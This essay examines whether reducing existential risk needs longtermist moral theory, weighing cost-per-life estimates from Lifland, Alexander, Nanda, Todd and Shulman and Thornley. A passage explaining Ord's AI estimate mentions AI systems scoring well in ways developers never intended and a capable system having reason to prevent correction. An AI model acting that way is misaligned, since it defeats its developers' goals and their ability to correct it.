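# Does reducing existential risk need its own moral argument, if nearly everyone agrees extinction is bad?

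## What a risk argument needs besides a probability

Existential risk is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, estimating how likely each is to cause such an event and looking for ways to reduce the risk. Some estimates are high. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take these figures as a starting point for public policy.

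Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but advocates of reducing existential risk disagree about how far that agreement supports their case. Some think it is nearly enough because people already want to prevent mass death, so advocates should focus on showing that the danger is real. Others reply that a person can agree that extinction is bad and still not know how much to spend on preventing it, what to give up, or whether it is any worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. They think answering those questions requires a moral theory, usually one that gives weight to people who do not yet exist.

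The dispute became explicit in 2022. "Longtermism", a view about the moral importance of future generations, was becoming the public label for work on existential risk within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and time. The Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund were making grants under that label, and the philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish a book defending the view. Before the book came out, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, and then the blogger Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), objected that to persuade most listeners, it was enough to tell them that they might die.

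### The terms

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies and none come after, for example because a pathogen kills us all. Greaves (2023) adds two qualifications in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will end some day, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so the worry is about a premature end. And if our descendants slowly evolved into another species with minds and lives as rich as ours, the extinction of Homo sapiens need not be a loss.

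Existential risk is a broader category than extinction risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines it as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where "humanity" also includes any new moral agents we might give rise to (Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Both definitions cover cases in which people survive. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord lists an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction. A totalitarian regime that used advanced technology to control the whole world permanently would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

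A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but may allow recovery. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at five billion deaths. A nuclear war could qualify if its smoke ruined harvests for years and the survivors eventually rebuilt. It would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity keeps its potential if it recovers, even if recovery takes many millennia. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1%. Bostrom calls disasters that humanity can recover from "endurable", but adds that this does not make them acceptable.

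In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that people today should treat the interests of future generations as *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism as the view that they should treat them as *the* key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define the weaker view in nearly the same words and have in mind effects thousands or even millions of years away. Someone who wants pandemic prevention to rank with schools and hospitals, partly for the sake of people born in the year 3000, is a longtermist, but only a strong longtermist thinks the year 3000 and everything after it should dominate the decision.

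In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the strong view more exactly. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (which might begin a hundred years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future. They defend both this claim about value and a parallel claim about duty, that far-future effects are also the most important factor in what we ought to do. Someone could accept the claim about value and reject the one about duty, for instance by holding that people may put their own children first even when a stranger's distant descendants would gain more.

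Two views about the value of adding people underlie this debate. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, illustrates this with a world of 100 people at well-being level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5. Each contains 1,000 units of well-being, so the total view ranks them equally. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, often only those alive now. Suppose a couple could have a happy child whose birth would not affect anyone else. On the total view the birth makes the world better, but on a person-affecting view it does not, because nobody would have been worse off without it. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the attitude behind such views is that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

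### From a probability to a recommendation

A successful technical argument about risk can show how likely a catastrophe is and how much a given action would reduce that likelihood. Ord's 10% estimate for existential risk from AI is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. The 20% is based on claims about engineering. Developers train AI systems to score well on a measure of success, and the systems often find ways to do so that their developers never intended. A sufficiently capable system might also have reason to prevent anyone from correcting it. With more work, the argument might also show that a certain research programme would cut the 20% to 15%.

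Even if all of that is true, it doesn't yet tell us what to do. A recommendation also depends on whether the outcome is bad, and how bad it is compared with the cost of the research programme. People don't notice this step in ordinary conversation because nearly everyone agrees that the outcome is bad. There is less agreement about how bad it is relative to that cost.

*Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) isolates the step with a case in which all the facts are certain. Next year the Earth will vaporise, painlessly killing everyone on it. We can prevent this, and humanity will then continue for a thousand more generations, most of them living good lives. But prevention will put each person now alive through a period of suffering that is slightly worse, for that person, than the prospect of a painless death. Should we prevent the disaster?

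Someone who takes Narveson's slogan at face value should answer no, because the living would be better off dying and, on that view, there is no moral reason to bring the later generations into being. Someone who thinks that more good lives make for more good should answer yes, and would do so at almost any level of harm to the living. They agree about every fact, so more evidence about the vaporisation or the reliability of the remedy would not reduce their disagreement.

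The two people in Thomas's example disagree only because preventing extinction would involve so much suffering. If the suffering were slightly less bad than death, both would choose prevention, one for the sake of the living and the other for everyone's sake. The moral theories disagree only above that level of suffering. If each later generation is as large as ours, and each life in it is worth about what a living person stands to lose, someone who holds the total view will accept roughly a thousand times as much suffering to prevent extinction as the neutral person will. Between those two limits, agreeing that extinction is bad doesn't settle whether to prevent it.

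So the people who want to rely on shared judgement have a reasonable case, because most real proposals require the living to sacrifice far less than their lives. But those proposals only reduce the risk of a catastrophe; they don't prevent one that was certain to happen. If a measure lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a thousand, a person who cares only about the living should accept a sacrifice at most about a thousandth as bad as death. (This is a simplification, since Thomas notes that neutrality is especially hard to interpret where an act only changes a risk.) When the reduction in risk is small, the two theories can therefore disagree about whether quite ordinary sacrifices are justified.

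### The basic inequality

The same reasoning fits on one line. An intervention is worth funding if

**(reduction in probability) × (people affected) × (value per life) > cost.**

If a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all of the roughly eight billion people alive. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they judge safety rules; Shulman and Thornley report that the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $80 billion, eighty times the cost. The programme easily passes a cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today.

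A programme that passes this test is worth more than it costs, but the money might still do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near term is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000 on average. If that cost held for very large sums, as they assume, $1 billion of bednets would save 250,000 people, while the extinction programme would save 8,000. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore buy the bednets.

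Counting future people changes only the number of people affected; the probability, the value per life and the cost stay the same. In the most modest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, which gives about 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of saving those is worth 100 million lives, 400 times what the bednets achieve, so the programme now comes out ahead without assuming that humanity settles other galaxies. It would match the bednets at 250 billion people, a total humanity would reach in only about 2,400 more years at ten billion lives a century.

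The larger number applies only under three conditions. The disaster must be extinction or something as permanent, since survivors who rebuild can still have most of those descendants. Humanity must also survive later dangers, or there will be few future lives to save. Finally, one must think it would be a loss if those future people never lived. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, the number stays at eight billion however long the future might have been.

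The facts can also settle the ranking without moral theory. If the same $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, the programme would save 800,000 living people in expectation, more than the bednets would. How much moral theory the case needs therefore depends partly on how much a given sum can reduce the risk. The larger the reduction, the stronger the case based on concern for living people alone.

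Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future people. With this estimate, from the top of the range, the inequality values the one-in-a-million programme at 10²⁶ lives, so no loss to the eight billion people now alive could outweigh it. Shulman and Thornley say that the argument overshoots. It is meant to show that governments should do more, but it also implies that they should impose extreme burdens on their citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

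### Four conclusions

These sums support claims of very different strength, and much of the argument about existential risk goes wrong because people do not say which one they are defending. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Extinction is bad.
2. More should be done to prevent it.
3. Preventing it should come ahead of other good causes.
4. Large benefits to living people should be given up for it.

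Even the weakest claim, that extinction is bad, can mean two things. Extinction would kill everyone alive, and it would also prevent future generations from existing. Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone separates the two. People who agree that extinction is bad may be thinking only of the deaths. Greaves observes that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, and that the answer plausibly depends on disputed questions about the value of populations.

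The badness of extinction does not by itself show that more should be done to prevent it. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that nothing can lower it, can agree that extinction would be terrible and still refuse to spend anything on prevention. Technical arguments mainly address these two doubts. If the risk is real and there is an affordable way to reduce it, the interests of people alive today may be enough to justify acting. Shulman and Thornley hold that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if future generations do not matter at all.

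Putting extinction ahead of other good causes requires showing that reducing the risk does more good than the alternatives, as in the comparison with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill have this kind of comparison in mind when they ask how a society should spend money that it could put to any use. The demand for sacrifice goes further, because it takes from people things they would otherwise have had. Shulman and Thornley's examples include cuts to pensions and medical care, and regulation so cautious that people now alive miss out on cures for diseases. They think a democratic government could not keep up such a policy and would be wrong to try.

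Many apparent disagreements are therefore between claims that can both be true. A critic can find it monstrous to withhold a cure from the living for the sake of people in the distant future and still support a larger budget for pandemic prevention. Showing that nearly everybody thinks extinction would be bad does not establish that a donor should stop buying bednets. Shulman and Thornley's claim that the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on longtermism is compatible with Greaves and MacAskill's claim that much of what we now prioritise would change if society adopted strong longtermism.

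## The case that "everyone could die" is enough

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (February 2022), Nanda argued that effective altruists could leave most of their moral philosophy out of introductory talks. Nanda reasoned that if you think AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in your lifetime, or that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance, most reasonable moral views already give you enough reason to work on those risks.

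Nanda rejects much of the philosophy he wants to leave out of the argument. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gives living people more weight than distant future ones, yet he works full time on AI safety. He estimates the risk from AI at 10–20%, so the 1% is a minimum. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, more than five times the 15 million he attributes to COVID-19. He doesn't think you have to accept expected-value reasoning as a general theory to find that frightening. Even people who have never heard of expected utility want bridges and planes to have a failure risk far below 0.1%.

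Alexander published his version in April. The journalist Matthew Yglesias published *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* in his newsletter Slow Boring later that year, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defended a more guarded version. Between them they make three claims: that saying everyone could die avoids disputed philosophy, that it gets people arguing about whether the risk is real, and that the philosophy would rarely change what anyone should do. You can accept any of these claims without the others, and the third is much the hardest to defend.

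### What the appeal avoids

Alexander's complaint in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* is about the order in which people hear things. Too many discussions of AI risk, he thought, began by asking the listener to value descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Yet the researcher Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) at 50% by 2052. If you were under about fifty, then, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know. The same goes for pandemics and nuclear war, since most of the projects that longtermist funds supported aimed to prevent disasters in the next ten to thirty years. Alexander also expected the shorter appeal to forestall the accusation that its supporters neglect people who are suffering now. (MacAskill replied that longtermism might win over just as many people, which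 is a matter for message tests.)

The possibility that everyone could die seems enough to support the modest conclusions that extinction is bad and that more should be done to prevent it, since hardly anyone needs a theory of population ethics to want to stay alive.

But the prospect of your own death is better at getting your attention than at justifying work on existential risk. Suppose that by spending your career on AI safety you could lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. That would be a splendid career, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. But it would improve your own chance of survival by only one in a million, which is about the risk people accept when they drive a couple of hundred miles. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who wrote the most detailed reply to Nanda and Alexander in August 2022, observed that someone who cared only about themselves and their family would do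 better to enjoy life than to work on AI alignment. The justification for the career is concern for eight billion people, nearly all of them strangers. Many people admire that motive, but a donor who has it will also consider helping strangers who are dying of malaria.

### Arguing about the right thing

Alexander's other reason for the short appeal is that it draws better objections. When people hear about the year 30,000, they ask whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions that far ahead. If they hear instead that they might die soon, they ask whether that's true, which he thinks is the question most in need of an answer.

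Yglesias imagines a researcher who, while studying a bednet programme, discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to drive humanity extinct within the lifetime of people now alive. The researcher would try to convince everyone that the parasite was real, without trying to convert them to the outlook that had led to the bednet research. Yglesias thinks the people worried about AI are in the same position. Their claim that AI may well kill everyone within a few decades is very controversial, but adding that we should try hard to stop it doesn't make it more controversial. He contrasts this with the early days of effective altruism, when the facts were dull (everyone agrees that public health programmes save more lives than aquariums) and the movement was challenging people's values.

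The example works because the parasite is *very likely* to kill everyone and because we assume that something can be done about it. In the discussion under his post, Nanda told a critic that a 1% chance of extinction, from a problem with fewer than 500 people working on it, felt "totally sufficient" to him. The critic answered that you also need a plan that makes the 1% smaller, and that in both AI and biology many people believe incautious work makes it larger. So a listener who fully accepts the danger may still reasonably want to know what their money or career would change.

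### When philosophy would change the decision

Alexander says longtermism does sometimes recommend things that "thoughtful short-termism" would not, "but pretty rarely". A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point, because the gain compounds over centuries, or try to slowly improve a civilisation's values. But Alexander rarely saw longtermists do either except for the nearer-term effects. Most of them expected the next hundred years to bring either the end of civilisation or a solution to most of its problems, so they wanted the same things as anyone planning for the next century.

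Alexander then tries to construct a case where longtermism would change the decision. In his example, you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kall all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living is indifferent, while a longtermist strongly prefers to remove the risk of war. Alexander says he had to rig the example, since almost nobody gets to save a billion people from poverty with certainty.

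His other example is closer to a real decision. He rounds the world's population down to seven billion, so a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity is worth about 7,000 lives. Saving that many people through the best health charities costs about $30 million, which is the most a donor who counts only the living should pay for the chance. The threshold has changed little since. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the cost of saving a life through its four recommended programmes at $3,500 to $5,500. Saving 8,000 lives, one millionth of today's population, would therefore cost $28 million to $44 million.

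Alexander also doubts that this choice comes up much, because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small and because $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland disputes both points. Paying $30 million for one in a million is the same rate as paying $3 billion for one in ten thousand, and a proposal then circulating among grantmakers was to pay up to $1 billion for one in ten thousand. The two rates differ by a factor of three, well within the error of such estimates. As for small probabilities, a day's work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million, and somebody still has to decide whether to pay for it. Lifland's argument is stronger, because donors choose between small amounts of each good and the comparison is the same at any scale, even if nobody can pay to lift a billion people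 out of poverty.

Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* is a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. He advises readers not to dismiss a thought experiment by saying that such choices don't arise. The utilitarian compares preventing 10,000 untimely deaths with lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. That reduction is worth 100 million lives if there is a 1% chance that a billion billion people will one day live, and 80 lives if only people alive now are counted.

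Karnofsky does not fully side with either version of himself. If these arguments were the only ones for reducing existential risk, he would spend a chunk of $1 billion on it, but probably not the majority. He focuses on AI because he thinks the risk is very big and very neglected, so it would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people are at stake. He is less sure about working on very small risks. His position is more careful than Alexander's because he specifies when the philosophy can safely be ignored.

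Nanda similarly concedes in his caveats that a person could accept his premises and still justifiably think that climate change, global poverty or factory farming is an even bigger problem. One reader objected that this undoes the post's conclusion, because if longtermism is what puts AI ahead of factory farming, it has large implications for what people should do. Nanda answered that most disagreements are in practice about facts, and that the moral ones can come later because they matter only to people who already accept the risk.

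### Lifland's table

Lifland tested the claim by estimating what it costs to save a life through each cause if future people count for nothing.

For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He took this to mean 1% of the existing risk and assumed thirty years of spending, or $3 billion in total. If the existing risk is Ord's 10%, that spending reduces it by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is eight million lives, at $375 each.

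Lifland had to adjust the figure for biology more. A published paper had estimated that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. With Ord's 3% estimate of that risk, this saves 2.4 million lives at $104,167 each, which is very expensive. But the paper called its estimate conservative, so Lifland thought the work might be ten to a hundred times more effective. He used the optimistic end, about $1,000 per life, because the same work probably also prevents deaths in smaller pandemics, which are much more likely.

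For nuclear war, he assumed a 40% chance over the next century, an average of five billion deaths if it happened, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. On those assumptions, the spending would save 20 million lives at $1,250 each. For global health he used GiveWell's figure at the time, and for animals he used an estimate that the best work is about ten times as effective as global health.

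| Cause | Main assumption | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | ten times as effective as global health | $450 (equivalent) |
| Biological risk | a hundred times as effective as a published estimate | $1,000 |
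| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

Lifland calls these costs approximately equal, even though AI comes out twelve times cheaper than global health, because by "approximately" he means within a factor of ten to a hundred. A twelvefold difference between GiveWell's estimates for two programmes would be huge, because both estimates rest on trials and monitoring. The $375 figure rests on a guess about how spending affects the probability of an unprecedented event. He concludes that putting existential risk first isn't a "slam dunk" on present lives alone, and that anyone who strongly prioritises it either cares about future people or is relying on debatable claims about how far money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

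Nuclear war is in the table because it usually leaves survivors. Someone who counts only present lives should regard a war that kills five billion people as five-eighths as bad as extinction, and on these figures it is also more likely. Lifland's arithmetic understates his case. He says he gave nuclear war the same tractability as biological risk, but he used $25 billion per 1% for nuclear war, while his $1,000 figure for biology implies about $2.4 billion. At $2.4 billion, preventing nuclear war would save lives for about $120 each, which is cheaper than AI. At $25 billion, biological work would cost more than $10,000 per life. Either way, a donor who counts only present lives might well switch from preventing extinction to preventing lesser catastrophes. That would not bother Nanda, who says the collapse of civilisation seems bad enough to him.

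The entry for existential risk in general is the weakest. It comes from the proposal to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of reduction in risk. As one reader pointed out, somebody's willingness to pay that price is no evidence that anyone could reduce the risk for that amount. If GiveWell announced that it would fund anything that saved a life for $500, we wouldn't learn that such a programme existed. The reader also suspected that the price already included the value of future lives, which would make it useless for finding out what follows when we ignore them. Lifland noted that the estimate drew partly on refuges, which might prevent extinction while most people died.

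### The AI figure with newer numbers

The estimate for AI is only as reliable as the probability of catastrophe it uses. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post, estimates that one more early-career safety researcher is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. It uses deliberately cautious assumptions, including a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which the author attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. After discovering the mistake, the author left the text unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

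With the corrected 25%, Lifland's calculation gives 20 million lives saved for $3 billion, or $150 each. GiveWell's current range is $3,500 to $5,500 per life, so AI safety comes out at least 23 times cheaper, and a donor who cares only about people alive today should fund it without much hesitation. With 0.75%, the cost rises to $5,000 per life, close to GiveWell's $5,500 estimate for bednets.

Nanda's minimum of 1% gives $3,750, almost exactly the break-even point. His minimum for biology is 0.1% instead of Ord's 3%, which raises Lifland's $1,000 to $30,000, several times the price of saving a child from malaria. So the two thresholds may show that somebody should be working on these problems, but they don't show that a donor should prefer them. For that you need a probability closer to Nanda's own 10–20%, or concern for future people, or a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

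Ord's 10% also covers catastrophes that people survive. If only one AI catastrophe in ten killed everyone, and we counted only deaths, the cost would again be $3,750. Every version of the calculation also uses an estimate, already several years old in 2022, of what $3 billion can achieve.

### Diminishing returns, and people who die in the meantime

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, agreed with Lifland, though for a different reason, that making existential risk the *top* priority probably depends on caring about future people. He thought the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective. But he expected the world to spend tens of billions, perhaps hundreds, over the next few decades. A donation now only adds to that total, and the last dollars spent probably have returns 10 to 100 times lower than the first billion.

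He had earlier calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it costs less than $234 billion. (At GiveWell's current prices, the threshold is $280 billion to $440 billion.) The first percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would make it about twenty times as cost-effective as those charities. The next might cost more than $100 billion, which would remove most of that advantage.

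This is why Todd thinks moderate concern for future people is enough. If diminishing returns make the work 10 to 100 times less effective, valuing all future generations together 10 to 100 times as much as the present one makes up for it. That multiple is small compared with the trillions of descendants in the usual longtermist calculations, and he thinks common-sense ethics already gives future generations some weight. Lifland mostly agreed, though he doubted that early spending had achieved easy gains. AI safety had no settled methods, and he wasn't sure that past efforts, apart from recruiting people to the field, had done more good than harm.

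Another reader noticed that the table assumes all eight billion people now alive would still be alive when the catastrophe came. Over a century they die and others replace them, and those who remain have fewer years to lose. Someone who is thirty today would be over a hundred in 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, a person who counts only people now alive should discount it heavily. The discount is small if the risk falls mostly in the next ten or fifteen years, because nearly everyone now alive would still be alive then. The case for reducing the risk therefore depends less on counting future people if AI is likely to become dangerous soon.

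The correction reduces the value of animal welfare work even more. Farmed chickens live between forty days and two years, so most of the hens that a cage reform would help haven't hatched yet. Few people who say they care about "the living" mean to exclude a child or a hen born next year. But if you count whoever is alive when the disaster happens, you are already counting some future people.

### How people actually choose

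Alexander replied that he couldn't tell whose decision the table was meant to inform. Animal welfare was the only ordinary cause in it that came close to AI, and a normal person choosing between stopping everyone they love from dying and giving chickens bigger cages won't consult a cost-effectiveness estimate. Effective altruists didn't strictly follow such estimates either, since at the time they spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined. A perfect philosopher would also have many other puzzles to settle, such as whether extinction is partly good because it would end factory farming.

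All this is fair when applied to ordinary people, but it doesn't help donors who want to do the most good with their money, and in 2022 some of them had a great deal to give. One commenter said the real question was how FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then funding longtermist projects, should spend its billions.

Yglesias replied to Lifland that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He takes AI risk seriously and does nearly everything he can about it, which is to write an occasional column, because writing about it every day would bore his readers and help nobody. He also gives 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's charities, so it is hard to say whether he has prioritised AI or malaria. He adds that the new money for catastrophic risk had so far come on top of the money for global health, not out of it. He has never heard anyone claim to have a plan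 with a high chance of averting extinction that was only $75 million short, and he's pretty sure that anyone with such a plan could get the money.

Although a columnist can do both, a donor has to choose where each dollar goes. The plans donors actually see have a low chance of averting extinction, and these are the cases on which the moral theories disagree.

Large donors often respond by dividing their money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds work on AI safety, but it also increased its annual support for GiveWell's programmes, as announced in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Alexander thinks most giving to other causes works like this, as a "moral parliament" in which each moral view gets a share of the budget, and that few people have calculated that the other cause is better. Donors who do this don't have to choose a single view, but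 they still have to decide how big each share should be, and their view about future people will affect that. Governments can use the easier test of cost-benefit analysis, as Shulman and Thornley do.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

The dispute came back in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into AI. The charity gave three reasons in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025): artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) posed significant risks, people had done little work to reduce them, and companies could plausibly build it soon. The version it posted for the effective altruism community named 2030 as a plausible date. The charity said it would leave its advice on other causes online but write little new about them, because most of the very best ways to have an impact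 with one's career now involved AGI.

A user called zdgroff, who works on AI full time and is mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, was disappointed by the 80,000 Hours announcement. In a comment on it, zdgroff argued that prioritising existential risk when choosing impartially between causes seems to require longtermism, possibly including "fanatical" views on which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh everything else. An organisation that attracts people with a general interest in doing good, zdgroff thought, should not stake everything on that. Robi Rahman replied "No it doesn't!" and quoted Alexander, but zdgroff thought Alexander's post was about rhetoric. zdgroff accepted that few conversations need longtermism and that existential risk may well deserve more public money at the margin without it, but ranking it above animal welfare and global health still seemed to require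 longtermism.

Michael Dickens made the same distinction. He wrote that caring about existential risk does not require longtermism, but that making it effective altruism's top priority probably requires "longtermism or something like it", because work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term and GiveWell's charities probably do too.

Greg Colbourn disagreed about GiveWell, suggesting that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost only a few billion dollars for each year of delay, or about $1 per year of healthy life saved. If the average living person has forty healthy years left, $3 billion would have to cut the chance of extinction by about one percentage point for that estimate to be right. That is ten times the reduction Lifland assumed for the same sum.

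Arden Koehler, who runs the charity's website, held a view similar to Todd's. She thought the risks from AGI were high enough that nobody needs fanatical views to put them first, "though it may require caring some about potential future beings". Dickens's claim about GiveWell is right if the risk is around 1% but wrong if it is around 25%. Even at 25%, a donor who thought animals mattered somewhat more than Lifland's estimate assumed could still prefer to help animals.

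People choosing a career, unlike donors, also have to consider personal fit, which can easily outweigh a twofold difference between causes. Lifland notes that one person may be an especially good fit for AI safety, while another may struggle to contribute directly and do more by donating to global health. 80,000 Hours also says it doesn't think everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

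### Whether the short pitch is honest

Lifland began his reply because he found it suspicious that people should work on AI whether they care about future people as much as present ones or not at all. Very different moral views do sometimes agree, but people who already favour a conclusion tend to find that everything supports it.

After working through the numbers, Lifland thought it very unclear that the two views agreed, so telling people that they did felt somewhat "intellectually dishonest" to him. This bothered him most when it came to recruiting people to work directly on existential risk, because he wanted them to do so for coherent reasons. He was less sure about donors, and even less sure about policymakers. Alexander had said that, to the extent he was a longtermist, it was because he thought human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland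 replied that the pitch would feel less dishonest if people said this, and that Alexander hadn't said it in his original post.

Lifland proposed introducing the risks first, saying clearly that many of them are near, and then explaining that they are such a high priority partly because of the long future humanity could have if it avoids them. He didn't want to go back to opening with the year 30,000. Todd also preferred to open with the danger and bring in future generations a few steps later.

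The announcement by 80,000 Hours raised a related worry about sending newcomers to the charity for general career advice. A student organiser at the University of Chicago wrote that his group had already felt uncomfortable doing so because the charity leaned so strongly towards AI. Another commenter complained that it would now be "a bit of a bait and switch". A third thought the change was an improvement, because it was better for advisers with strong views about where their advice led to say so than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

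By that standard the short pitch is honest when Nanda makes it, because he isn't a longtermist and his reason is the danger to people now alive. Alexander accepts that philosophers who are motivated by longtermism should say so. A recruiter's motive matters in practice if estimates of the risk change. If the risk from AI turned out to be 0.5%, a recruit who joined only because of the danger might sensibly leave for a malaria charity, and could fairly complain if the person who recruited them had always intended to stay anyway.

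## The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

An American agency that wants to make cars safer has to show that the benefits are greater than the cost. Governments don't usually have to show that a programme would do more good than every other use of the money. Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, apply this cost-benefit test to disasters that could kill most of humanity. They conclude that the American government should spend far more on preventing them, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans.

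### What people pay to avoid small risks

To compare lives with dollars, economists find out what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. This figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and it doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

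Some researchers ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death. Others infer this from behaviour, such as how much people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra they earn for servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. The results vary a good deal. The Department of Transportation's estimate of $11.8 million, for instance, came with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

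Agencies also discount benefits that come later. The White House office that oversees regulation tells them to run their analyses at annual rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a life saved ten years from now counts about half as much as one saved today.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to get at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Such a catastrophe would kill more than half the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

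They then put together a package of measures. The biggest items are the pandemic plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget and a "Nucleic Acid Observatory", which would monitor waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. The package also includes research on AI safety and governance, and steps to make nuclear war less likely, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. It would cost $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion.

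Shulman and Thornley assume the package would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, but they don't offer much of an argument for this. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one but differ wherever we are uncertain. They think the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they consider a low bar.

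Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost up front and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

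About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. The benefit to them alone is therefore about $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting anyone born later, even in the next decade.

Shulman and Thornley think these assumptions are too cautious, and they also give a version with the values they find more reasonable.

| | Cautious version | Less cautious version |
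|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | just over 20 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first row, which has the least evidence behind it. A reduction of 0.5 points would mean removing more than a quarter of the risk they attribute to the decade. But even with the cautious values in the other rows, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

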